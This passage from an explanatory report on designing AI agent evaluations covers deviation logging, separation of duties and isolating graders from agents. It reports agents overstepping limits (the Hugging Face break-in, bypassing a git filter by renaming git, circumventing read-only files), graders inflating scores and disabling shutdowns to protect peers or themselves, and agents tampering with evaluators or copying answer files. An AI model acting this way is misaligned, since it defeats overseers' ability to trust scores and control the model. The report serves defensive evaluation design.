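Deleting a log line can be an important deviation, even if the line was only a duplicate warning and the score is sound. Completeness is one of the grounds for calling a deviation important, and without another copy nobody can establish that the line was harmless. The same deletion would have been routine if the plan had allowed automatic deletion of old log files, with a backup elsewhere.

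### Two agent studies that reported their departures

Some researchers who run experiments on agents already publish a plan and account for departures from it. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave sixteen agents a database of 12,499 porous materials and up to a week each to find the best one for storing methane. Kim randomly assigned eight agents to work under seven enforced checks, such as rerunning the final calculation. The other eight received the same scientific guidance without enforcement. Before launch, Kim publicly posted a hash of the plan, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the files.

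Kim then logged five amendments covering the audit procedures, protected files, costs and the end of the campaign. Some reached agents that were already working. None changed the scientific task, the simulation method or the answer key.

The plan also included an adaptation, which was to run four more agents if the main comparison gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.25, which would be suggestive but weak evidence of a difference. The p-value was 1.0, so the extra agents did not run. Without such a rule, adding agents after a result that narrowly missed significance would have given Kim another chance to find a significant one.

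During the campaign, a shared folder delivered one agent's files to two others, and a false notice about the computing system led four agents to abandon work. Kim repeated the analysis without the affected agents. In the full data, all eight checked agents had reproduced their main result from saved files, compared with one of the eight unchecked agents. Without the two that received another agent's files, the counts were seven of seven checked agents and one of seven unchecked agents.

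*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether long prompts describing a scientific profession help a model solve problems in that field. On 60 bioinformatics problems, the prompts seemed to hurt, lowering the solve rate by 10.0 percentage points. Kassis had frozen an analysis plan before the main runs but later found two errors in the code that read the answers. The paper reports both the corrected drop of 10.0 points and the uncorrected drop of 9.4, so readers can see how little the correction mattered.

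Other deviations were harder to fix. The model's provider rejected the high reasoning setting that Kassis had planned for one comparison. Kassis requested a minimal setting instead, but the model still produced reasoning, so Kassis does not present those runs as a test with reasoning switched off. Kassis also changed the method for estimating uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than eight topics. An appendix to the paper lists every deviation.

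Kim's public hash protects better against undisclosed edits than Kassis's local plan, because outsiders can check it. But most of the deviations in both studies came from the researcher, the provider or the infrastructure. Evaluators of a busy test agent may have to grade thousands of small changes, far more than either study did.

### Tests that have to change their target

Some tests work only if the tester changes things. In a penetration test, a client hires someone to break into its systems, and the two sides agree beforehand on which systems and methods are in scope. A break-in within those limits is part of the test, but using the same technique on another company's server is a deviation and possibly a crime. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face went far outside the scope of ExploitGym.

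Auditing agents have even wider permissions. In an alignment audit, an *auditor* model tries to find out whether another model, the *target*, will misbehave. With the auditing tool Petri, evaluators give the auditor a *seed*, a short instruction specifying the type of audit, and the auditor invents the rest. It plays the user, writes the replies to the target's tool calls, and can normally rewind the conversation to try another approach. Because the auditor creates the target's whole environment, a made-up tool reply is part of the test.

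An auditor deviates from the test when it departs from its seed. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely audits kept to the seed while the auditor revised its actions to look more like real use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, audits beat real transcripts for realism in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. But adherence to the seed fell for all four targets, most steeply for GPT-5.5.

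Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the steep fall in adherence to the feedback the auditor received. A copy of the target model criticised each draft, and GPT-5.5 took the seed's goal into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Realism still improved on the seeds where adherence had not fallen, so drift from the instructions does not explain the whole gain.

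A test plan should have a separate rule for rewinding that sets the number of branches and specifies which of them will count. Ahlqvist and colleagues switched rewinding off in their main experiments, so each audit produced a single conversation to score. For comparison, they switched it back on, gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, and selected the branch with the most concerning behaviour. This is a good way to learn whether anything can make a model misbehave, but a poor way to estimate how often it does, because the auditor had many attempts and the researchers kept the worst result.

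In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave their auditor less freedom. They cut a real coding session partway through and had the auditor continue it for at most three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results. Judges read the whole session but scored only what the target did after the cut.

A general ban on changes would be useless for agents whose task is to improve a model, as in PostTrainBench. The test plan has to separate permitted improvements from forbidden ones.

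### Fixing the allowed changes in advance

A useful list of allowed changes specifies the component, the action, the time and any conditions. "The agent may restart the booking server between tasks, at most five times" can settle a dispute over whether a restart was allowed, whereas "The agent may prepare the service" leaves nearly all of these details open. A permission can still be broad if someone can check its conditions. Kim's instructions, for example, let agents modify the materials in the database as long as each new structure stayed electrically balanced and came from a documented, reproducible procedure. Eight agents built 2,253 structures under this rule. They could also write their own analysis tools, but not alter the simulation method behind a final claim.

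No list anticipates every problem, so the plan also needs a procedure for requests the list doesn't cover. In Wang and colleagues' method for testing agentic services, the system checks each consequential action before it happens, then allows it, denies it, holds it, or passes it to someone with authority. If the system cannot establish that a mandatory condition holds, it must not treat the condition as satisfied. Agents also need a practical way to ask questions. Kim's agents sent 58 queries, 54 of them about infrastructure, and received operational help but no scientific advice. When an instruction was unclear, they were to proceed under it and log the ambiguity.

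The list of allowed changes can also be too strict. If the agent has to restart the service six times and the plan allows five, the evaluators will spend time on a deviation they learn nothing from. The FDA recommends flexible time windows and fewer unnecessary requirements for the same reason.

If the agent needs to experiment, evaluators can give it a copy of the system. The agent can change settings in the copy to find out why a booking fails, and then propose a repair, leaving the original untouched. The copy must be similar enough to the original for the diagnosis to apply to both. For example, a fault that appears only with ten million customers would not show up in a copy with ten.

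Evaluators can also let the agent finish preparing or improving the system, then freeze that version and remove the agent's write access before taking measurements. PostTrainBench comes close to this by scoring the submitted model after the agent has finished. Under EMA's guideline, clinical trial sponsors similarly restrict editing of the data-collection tools before they hand over the data for final analysis.

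Freezing protects only the measurement. The frozen version still contains any changes the agent made, such as SetupX's fake package, so evaluators also have to inspect the change phase. The two-phase design also cannot replace audits and other tests in which the tester has to respond to the target during the test.

### Estimating the tester's influence

Evaluators may still not know whether the permissions they granted affect the scores. They can find out with an experiment in which a random draw gives the agent either write access or read-only access in each run. Both groups get the same agent and instructions, fresh copies of the service, and a grader that the agent cannot reach. The estimated influence, *D*, is a simple difference:

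*D* = mean score with write access − mean score with read-only access

Randomly assigning which runs get a change is essential because agents tend to make their changes on hard tasks, so comparing runs with and without a change might otherwise mostly compare hard tasks with easy ones. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured.

Suppose the company assigns half the easy tasks and half the hard tasks to each kind of access, with these invented results:

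| Tasks | Passes with write access | Passes with read-only access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 of 50 (96%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 2 points |
| Hard | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| All | 83 of 100 (83%) | 67 of 100 (67%) | 16 points |

For the easy or hard tasks alone, the standard error of the difference is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*], where *p* and *q* are the pass rates with write and read-only access, and *n* and *m* are the corresponding numbers of runs. For the hard tasks this gives √(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 0.095, so the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 49 points. For all tasks together, allowing for the split into easy and hard, it is about 6 to 26 points. Write access clearly raises the score in this example, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

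The comparison works only if read-only agents can run the tests. They cannot, for example, create a customer with an expired card, so a script should set up every scenario in both groups before the agent starts. Otherwise *D* would partly measure failures to set up scenarios.

Each run must also stay in the group it was drawn into, even if an agent with write access changes nothing or a read-only agent gets around the restriction. Regrouping runs by what the agent did would bring back the problem that the draw solved.

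*D* is the average effect of granting access. It does not measure how many runs were contaminated, since changes that raise some scores and lower others can cancel out. It can also include the effect of changes that the plan allows, such as restarts. To isolate the effect of forbidden changes, evaluators should give the read-only group the same restarts through a separate tool.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. With pass rates around 75%, the company would need nearly 1,200 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Kim's experiment used the same kind of random assignment but varied the checks instead of the permissions. With sixteen agents, it showed that the checks made agents rerun their calculations, but it could not show whether the checks improved the conclusions, because fifteen of the sixteen chose the same defective database entry as the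 best material.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

An important deviation in a clinical trial can lose an observation that cannot be replaced, because a doctor cannot take back a dose. In a software test, the evaluator can often restore a snapshot and repeat the run, so a similar deviation may waste only some computing time.

Evaluators who rerun only disappointing results will inflate the score, because every repeat is another chance to pass. It is tempting to rerun whatever looks odd, so evaluators should state in the plan when a repeat is allowed. Kassis reran calls that failed for technical reasons but never wrong answers.

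Restoration has limits too. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or reverse a payment that has left the test environment. The model behind an agent may also change. Kim's transcripts identify the model only by a general name, so nobody can rerun the study on a version known to be identical.

Trial rules also assume a fair amount of good faith. The FDA describes deviations as generally unintentional, but an agent may look for gaps in the rules. Lim and Neo cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which a filter blocked commands to the version-control program git and Claude Mythos 5 got past it by giving git another name.

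In one of Lim and Neo's own scenarios, the model being tested, rather than an agent running the test, had to edit a file but received a read-only error. Some models bypassed the protection. After the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in some runs.

The plan for a test agent should state that any change not on the list is a deviation. The FDA's narrower definition would be risky here, though in a hospital it reasonably excludes a missing signature that the protocol never mentioned. The broader rule will produce more trivial entries, but software can sort many of them, and the agent cannot defend a change by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

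A hospital that misreads a protocol mainly affects its own patients, but an evaluation may use the same agent in thousands of runs. If one copy finds a gap in the test plan and changes the system as a result, the others can probably do the same. Evaluators should therefore check every run for that change before deciding how serious it is.

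## Which roles must be kept apart?

A list of allowed changes does little good if the agent making the changes also decides which ones the list allows. Banks, laboratories and drug companies have long addressed this problem with *separation of duties*, dividing a task so that no one person can both make an error, deliberate or not, and keep others from finding it.

### How other fields divide the work

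Clark and Wilson brought the principle into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies mainly want computers to keep secrets, whereas businesses mainly want to stop people falsifying accounts. In their example, a company splits a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different employee performs each step, a buyer who wants to pay a fake supplier needs accomplices.

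Their model lets users change important data only through certified procedures, which are programs that someone has checked to make sure they keep valid data valid. The system stores a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and each procedure writes to a log that users can add to but not rewrite. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, because they could otherwise approve a fraudulent payment program and then use it. A grading script is a procedure of this kind. When the repairing agent in Lee's study loosened a check and then reran the test, it in effect certified its own procedure and ran it.

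The division doesn't have to be permanent. A clerk may enter some payments and approve others, as long as she never does both for the same payment. Security engineers call this *dynamic* separation of duty. By the same logic, an agent that tests one service could check the tests of another service. In a reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland give an example of dynamic separation from commercial practice. They also describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions whose policy was sensible and included separation of duty, even though it broke Clark and Wilson's rules.

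US law takes this approach to the laboratory studies that drug companies run before testing a drug in people. 21 CFR 58.35, reproduced by FindLaw, requires every testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that monitors its studies. "For any given study", the unit must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct it. A toxicologist could therefore inspect a colleague's study but not her own. A parallel rule for safety tests of chemicals, in eCFR's *Quality assurance unit*, has the same wording. The unit checks, among other things, that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation. But it is part of the same laboratory, so it is not independent of the employer.

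Clinical trials divide the work further. The sponsor appoints monitors to check the investigators' data against hospital records. Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor whether to continue. The committee may learn which treatment is ahead, but the investigators normally may not, because knowing could affect whom they enrol and how they treat patients. Trials therefore restrict what people know as well as what they can do. Lee's repairing agent, by contrast, saw the result of every rerun, so it could choose repairs to improve that result.

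Financial auditors may not audit their own work. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from keeping a client's books or designing its financial systems, among other services. An auditor who had designed the system would have a reason to judge it leniently. Even if she were honest, she would tend to miss the same problems she missed when designing it.

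### Six powers in an evaluation

Every evaluation needs someone to write the test plan, make any changes the plan requires to the system under test, run the test, grade the results, keep the record, and decide which runs to exclude. Combining two of these roles is worst when it lets the same person or agent distort the result and also hide the distortion or declare it acceptable.

| Powers held together | What the holder could do |
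|---|---|
| Changing the system and keeping the record | Patch the booking service and leave no trace |
| Running the test and keeping the record | Try a task five times and log only the pass |
| Grading and keeping the record | Edit the evidence to fit the score |
| Deciding on exclusions and keeping the record | Make excluded runs vanish from the total |
| Changing the system and grading | Declare its own repair a success |
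| Grading and deciding on exclusions | Throw out runs because they failed |

Four of these pairs include the record. If the record is reliable, other people can discover most kinds of misuse and often recompute the score. Evaluators should therefore take the record out of the test agent's control first. This is also among the easiest separations to make, since the harness can usually write the log without the agent's help.

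A grader who also discards broken runs can raise the pass rate by choosing which ones to exclude. This last pair in the table looks the most harmless, because somebody has to discard broken runs and the grader has already looked at them. But if the booking service passes 134 of its 200 runs (67%) and the grader excludes 20 failed runs as "infrastructure faults", the pass rate rises to 134 of 180 (74%). Excluding 20 runs without regard to their scores would, on average, remove about 13 passes and 7 failures and leave the rate at 67%. Real faults do cause failures, so an honest list of exclusions would probably also contain a disproportionate share of failed runs. But someone who can't see the scores has to look for the same fault in all 200 logs, including those of runs that passed.

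Drug manufacturers face a similar choice when a batch may be bad. *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (CFR, 2019) gives a quality control unit the authority to approve or reject materials and finished drugs, and to review production records to make sure that someone has fully investigated any errors. Whoever decides on exclusions in an evaluation likewise needs to provide both a decision about the run and an explanation of what went wrong in it.

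Other roles can be combined under some conditions. Most test agents have to both change the system and run the test, which is acceptable if someone else keeps the record and does the grading. An agent may also grade the test it runs if grading only means comparing a booking number with a fixed answer, and someone else can repeat the comparison. If grading means judging whether a reply was helpful, the agent could favour its own work. A tester can flag runs for exclusion, but someone else should examine them and decide, because the tester could discard runs that its own changes had spoiled.

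Whoever writes the test plan can hold any one of the other powers with little risk, provided the plan is final before the first run and someone else has a dated copy. But anyone who can amend the plan during the test can turn any deviation into an allowed change, so an agent that runs the test should be able to request amendments but not approve them.

How far to separate the roles depends on who will rely on the result and how easily they can undo a mistake. A programmer who wants to know whether a new button works can give one agent all six powers and then check by clicking the button. If the company will use the pass rate to decide whether to open the booking service to the public, it should divide the powers. An engineer could write the plan and decide on exclusions without seeing the scores, while the agent prepares and runs the tests. The other two powers, grading and recording, could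 go to a script and a log, each controlled by a different administrator.

### Are two copies of a model two parties?

The company might have one instance of a model run the tests and another instance of the same model grade them, each with its own credentials and neither able to do the other's job. This is worth doing because it prevents the tester from editing the grader, whatever its reasons. But an organisation that splits a job between two employees also expects them to make different mistakes and have different interests, and separate credentials don't make two instances of the same model differ in either way.

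A small calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of forbidden changes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then:

probability that both miss a change = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The monitor results in ImpossibleBench suggest that 40% is a realistic value for *m*. With two independent checkers, 16% of the changes would then get past both. That share would rise to 28% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 40% with a correlation of 1, at which point the second checker would add nothing. Evaluators can estimate the correlation for their own checkers by planting known changes and counting how many both checkers miss.

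Two instances of the same model have the same blind spots from training, and they often look at the same evidence, which is how SetupX's verifier came to approve invented packages. Their errors aren't perfectly correlated, since they may have different instructions and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. A short script that compares every file with a snapshot may be a better checker than another copy of the model, because it fails for different reasons.

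Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation fails when employees collude. They suggested choosing people for each operation at random, so that a conspirator can't count on an accomplice performing the next one. Random choice is no protection if every candidate is a copy of the same model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents needed a message board to organise their attack, but two copies of a model might not need to communicate, because if one is inclined to let a failing test through, the other probably is too.

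### Graders that protect a colleague

The closest published evidence about a grader's aims comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026). The researchers had a "critic" agent either evaluate another agent, its peer, or manage the server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model). They designed the tasks so that faithful work would lead to the peer's shutdown, and nobody asked the critic to prevent this. The critic learned only how well the two had worked together, through company files or a summary in its memory. The summary included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

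In one task, the critic scored 20 of the peer's answers, which were bad enough that an honest total fell below the threshold for keeping the peer. In another, it graded a year of financial results whose steady losses deserved the lowest mark. Another version gave the critic write access to the configuration file that controlled shutdowns, so it could grade honestly and then prevent the shutdown. The remaining tasks tested whether the critic behaved differently when it believed nobody was watching, and whether it would copy the peer's weights to another server against instructions.

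All eight models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, protected the peer in some way. They protected trusted peers more, but also protected peers with a poor record, and Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Kahn also reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct, but gives no rate for inflated scores. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% without one.

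Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient, but it harms a measurement much less than a quietly inflated score, because the evaluators can see that a grade is missing.

These rates come from scenarios in which the critic could see that a low score would end the peer's existence, and a grader at a booking service would rarely face anything like that. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to protect themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of reaching their goal, but Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

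Other researchers later repeated the core experiments on five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and trust level. In most scenarios, the models again gave trusted peers more protection. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged setup, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure therefore can't be treated as a stable property of the model.

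The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired over a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the critics protected the human about as much as they protected the AI peer.

This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to hurt someone with a bad grade fits the results better, though the experiment did not test it directly. If this is the cause, using a grader from a different developer would reduce shared mistakes but not the leniency. Evaluators would do better to hide who produced the work and what will happen if it fails.

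The replication suggests that choosing a different model is unlikely to be an easy fix. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected the peer more, although the trend was uneven. This is a drawback for evaluators who use a small model as a grader to save money. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### Evaluators inside the companies

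A company that evaluates its own model holds all six powers, no matter how carefully it divides them among its staff and agents. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a team from METR gets employee-like access and publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

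A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) are also narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

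| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited by agreement, for six people over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; findings based on talks with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
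| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts for six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He likens Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment, and its unredacted report goes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

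Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR had worse terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026). A company with that right can block publication of an unfavourable evaluation.

The outsiders now help plan and grade the tests. The companies still control the models, keep nearly all the records, and decide which evidence the public sees. The power to redact evidence is like the power to exclude test runs, except that the organisation being evaluated holds it.

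METR's first reports on Anthropic show how this works in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low. But it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it was able to publish that view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

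The chair of a UK House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to share the unredacted report, even with the committee, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than not knowing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

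### Who should repair the harness?

Separating these roles slows the work, and the agent that saw a test fail often knows best why it failed. A reviewer who wasn't involved has to reconstruct the problem and may fix it less well. In Lee's study, a rule that sent every repair to a human would have nearly stopped the work.

Evaluators can separate proposing a repair from approving it and still use most of what the agent knows. The agent can diagnose the fault, write the patch and explain it, and someone else decides whether to apply it. Under Clark and Wilson's model, a procedure needs certification once for each version, not each time someone runs it. If the booking agent proposes the same change to a setting in 30 runs, one decision can cover all 30. If each approval takes 15 minutes, the total wait would be 15 minutes rather than seven and a half hours.

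Anthropic fears that hurried teams may approve changes without understanding them. A reviewer who does this delays the work without keeping the roles separate. For a change to the grader, the reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same saved outputs and read every case in which the score differs. There may be a dozen such cases out of 200, and reading them is a far better use of the reviewer's time than checking that the patch looks tidy.

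Some repairs are too urgent to wait, for example when the harness breaks at night with thousands of runs in progress. The evaluators can give the agent write access that expires after an hour, with an alert sent to a person. They should then treat runs made after the repair as provisional until someone has reviewed it. The roles are less separate while the access lasts, but the work continues and the number of runs in doubt is limited.

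A researcher working alone has nobody to share the six powers with. She can post a hash of her plan before she starts, as Kim did, and publish the raw outputs and grading code so that others can regrade the runs. Publishing them protects the result only if someone does so.

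## How can a test be built so that the agent cannot alter the result?

If a company assigns the grading to a separate script but leaves that script in a folder the test agent can edit, the agent can still alter the result. The company therefore has to enforce the separation, and its options range from a sentence in the prompt to a grader on another machine.

### Telling the agent not to touch the test

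An instruction is easy to add, and sometimes it is enough. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) left the tests and solutions of 89 command-line tasks where agents could find them. With the mildest of four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol used them in 15.9% of its runs. A stricter prompt cut this to 5.7%, and the two strictest cut it to zero. But zero in 88 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could still mean many affected runs in an evaluation with thousands.

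Other models found ways around the wording. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, but reasoned that the ban did not cover running the scripts inside it, which it had already done. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied one of the grader's input files out of the folder despite the same ban. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that forbidding hacks in three puzzle games lowered the hacking rate in all five models tested, though by less than its researchers expected. This fits with ImpossibleBench, where strict wording did little on large software projects.

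An instruction is still worth writing, but it can't be the only protection, since the agent decides whether to follow it.

### Read-only files and narrower permissions

If a file is read-only, the operating system blocks edits to it even if the agent tries to make them. This protects only what is in the file. In *BAITBENCH*, agents could not edit the evaluator, but the correct answers for the public test set were in the same workspace, protected only by an instruction. The researchers left the answers there deliberately to see which agents would use them, but many people who run evaluations have left answers exposed by accident.

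*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 419 exploits from public runs of three benchmarks and estimated which ones each common restriction, used alone, would have made impossible. Read-only task files would have closed the route in about a third of the tasks where agents had gained control of something the grader relied on. In the rest, the agents had gone through software libraries, running services or the submitted work itself. Running the agent without administrator rights would have closed about half. Blocking the network would have closed only 2%, because nearly all the exploits were local.

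These are probably overestimates, since an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends giving agents unrestricted access, because tight permissions waste their time and make the task hard in uninteresting ways. It protects the tests instead by having the harness copy them into the environment only after the agent has finished.

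Removing files that an agent could exploit can work very well. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied from it. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly. Across 13 models, simple restrictions of this kind cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents solved as many tasks as before.

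### Locking the evaluator

Some evaluators have to give the agent a copy of the grading script so that it can measure its own progress. They can use a *hash*, the kind of fingerprint that Kim posted for the research plan, to check whether the script has changed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 64 characters, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash.

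The evaluators compute a hash of the test script before the run, store it where the agent cannot edit it, and compute the hash again afterwards. If the two hashes differ, the script has changed, though the change may not have affected the score. Matching hashes do not rule out tampering, because the agent may have edited the script and then restored it, or replaced a library that the script loads.

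With a *locked* evaluator, the harness computes the official score using a clean copy kept elsewhere, so the agent's changes to its own copy don't affect that score. Atinafu and Cohen tested this in RewardHackingAgents, where an agent edits the code that trains and evaluates a small machine-learning model. They compared four access regimes, first with a scripted attacker that tried both to tamper with the evaluator and to leak test data into training.

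| Regime | Official score | Test data during training | What the scripted attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | From the agent's copy | Readable | Tampering and leakage |
| Evaluator locked | From the clean copy | Readable | Leakage |
| Test data denied | From the agent's copy | Blocked | Tampering |
| Fully locked | From the clean copy | Blocked | Neither |

The attacker's results were the same in every episode. Locking the evaluator did not reduce leakage, and blocking access to the test data did not reduce tampering.

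The study had three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. For each of two language models and each regime, Atinafu and Cohen ran 120 episodes with the scripted attacker, 120 with a control that changed nothing, and 240 with "natural" agents that were asked only to improve the score, for a total of 3,840 episodes.

The natural agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data during training. The score was compromised in 50% of episodes when the evaluator was editable and in none when it was locked. The 50% figure combines equal numbers of episodes from two agents with different prompts, so one agent may have tampered almost every time and the other hardly ever.

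Locking the evaluator increased the median duration of the natural agents' episodes by 25–31%. In the control episodes, full locking added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation and checking that active agents trigger.

The zero is unsurprising, because a locked harness is designed to replace the agent's score with the trusted one. The finding that each lock left the other route open is more useful. The 50% is a poor guide to how often current agents would tamper, because it comes from only three tasks and two small, old models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen.

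### Why patches fail in a shared environment

Many popular benchmarks have lacked even these protections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an agent that audits a benchmark by trying to score as high as it can without doing the work. Across ten benchmarks covering programming, web browsing and computer use, it reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task.

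BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Two of the most damaging kinds were basic design choices, in which the agent and the evaluator shared an environment or the evaluator accepted output that the agent could influence. BenchJack measures what a determined attacker could do, so these flaws don't show that published scores came from cheating.

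Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. After one round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had better isolation. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four and to zero on two of them. Patching individual flaws achieved little on benchmarks where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment.

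### Scoring in a fresh environment

The agent's work can be scored in an environment the agent has never had access to. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work on a software project in one container, then extracts its code changes and applies them in a new container. It restores every test file to its original state before running the tests. It also deletes any version history from after the task's starting point, since that history may contain the solution.

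A fresh container with the original test would have helped with nonebot2, the project for which SetupX invented a missing key. It would have restored the signature that the agent changed. It would also have excluded the invented package, unless the evaluators copied that over with the rest of the agent's work.

Zheng and colleagues found that starting each run in a fresh environment would not, alone, have prevented any of the exploits they studied. Scoring in a separate environment would have closed the exploit's route in 82–95% of the affected tasks, across four kinds of exploit: seeing hidden material, controlling what the grader relies on, giving the grader undeclared files, and supplying the score directly.

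Attackers who know how the grading works can still defeat it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the grading of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, into a separate environment. They then let one agent search for remaining exploits while another repaired the grader. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attacks on the grading succeeded.

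| What the attacker knew | Original benchmark | Separate grading | Separate grading and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Running the tests in a separate environment made published exploits much less useful, but it barely slowed an attacker who could read the grader. The submitted code still has to run in the new environment, which also holds the tests and the verdict. In one task, the whole project folder was transferred to the new environment, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The repairs limited the transfer to the one file the task was about.

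### What an agent gains by reading the grader

An agent can raise its score by reading the grader, without changing anything. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies program evolution, in which agents write many versions of a program and keep those that score best. The researchers ran three such systems on a signal-processing task, three times with the grader's code exposed and three times with it protected. They then scored the resulting programs on the original test cases, new cases of the same kinds, and cases with unfamiliar signals and noise.

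| System | Gain from exposure, original cases | New cases, same kinds | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

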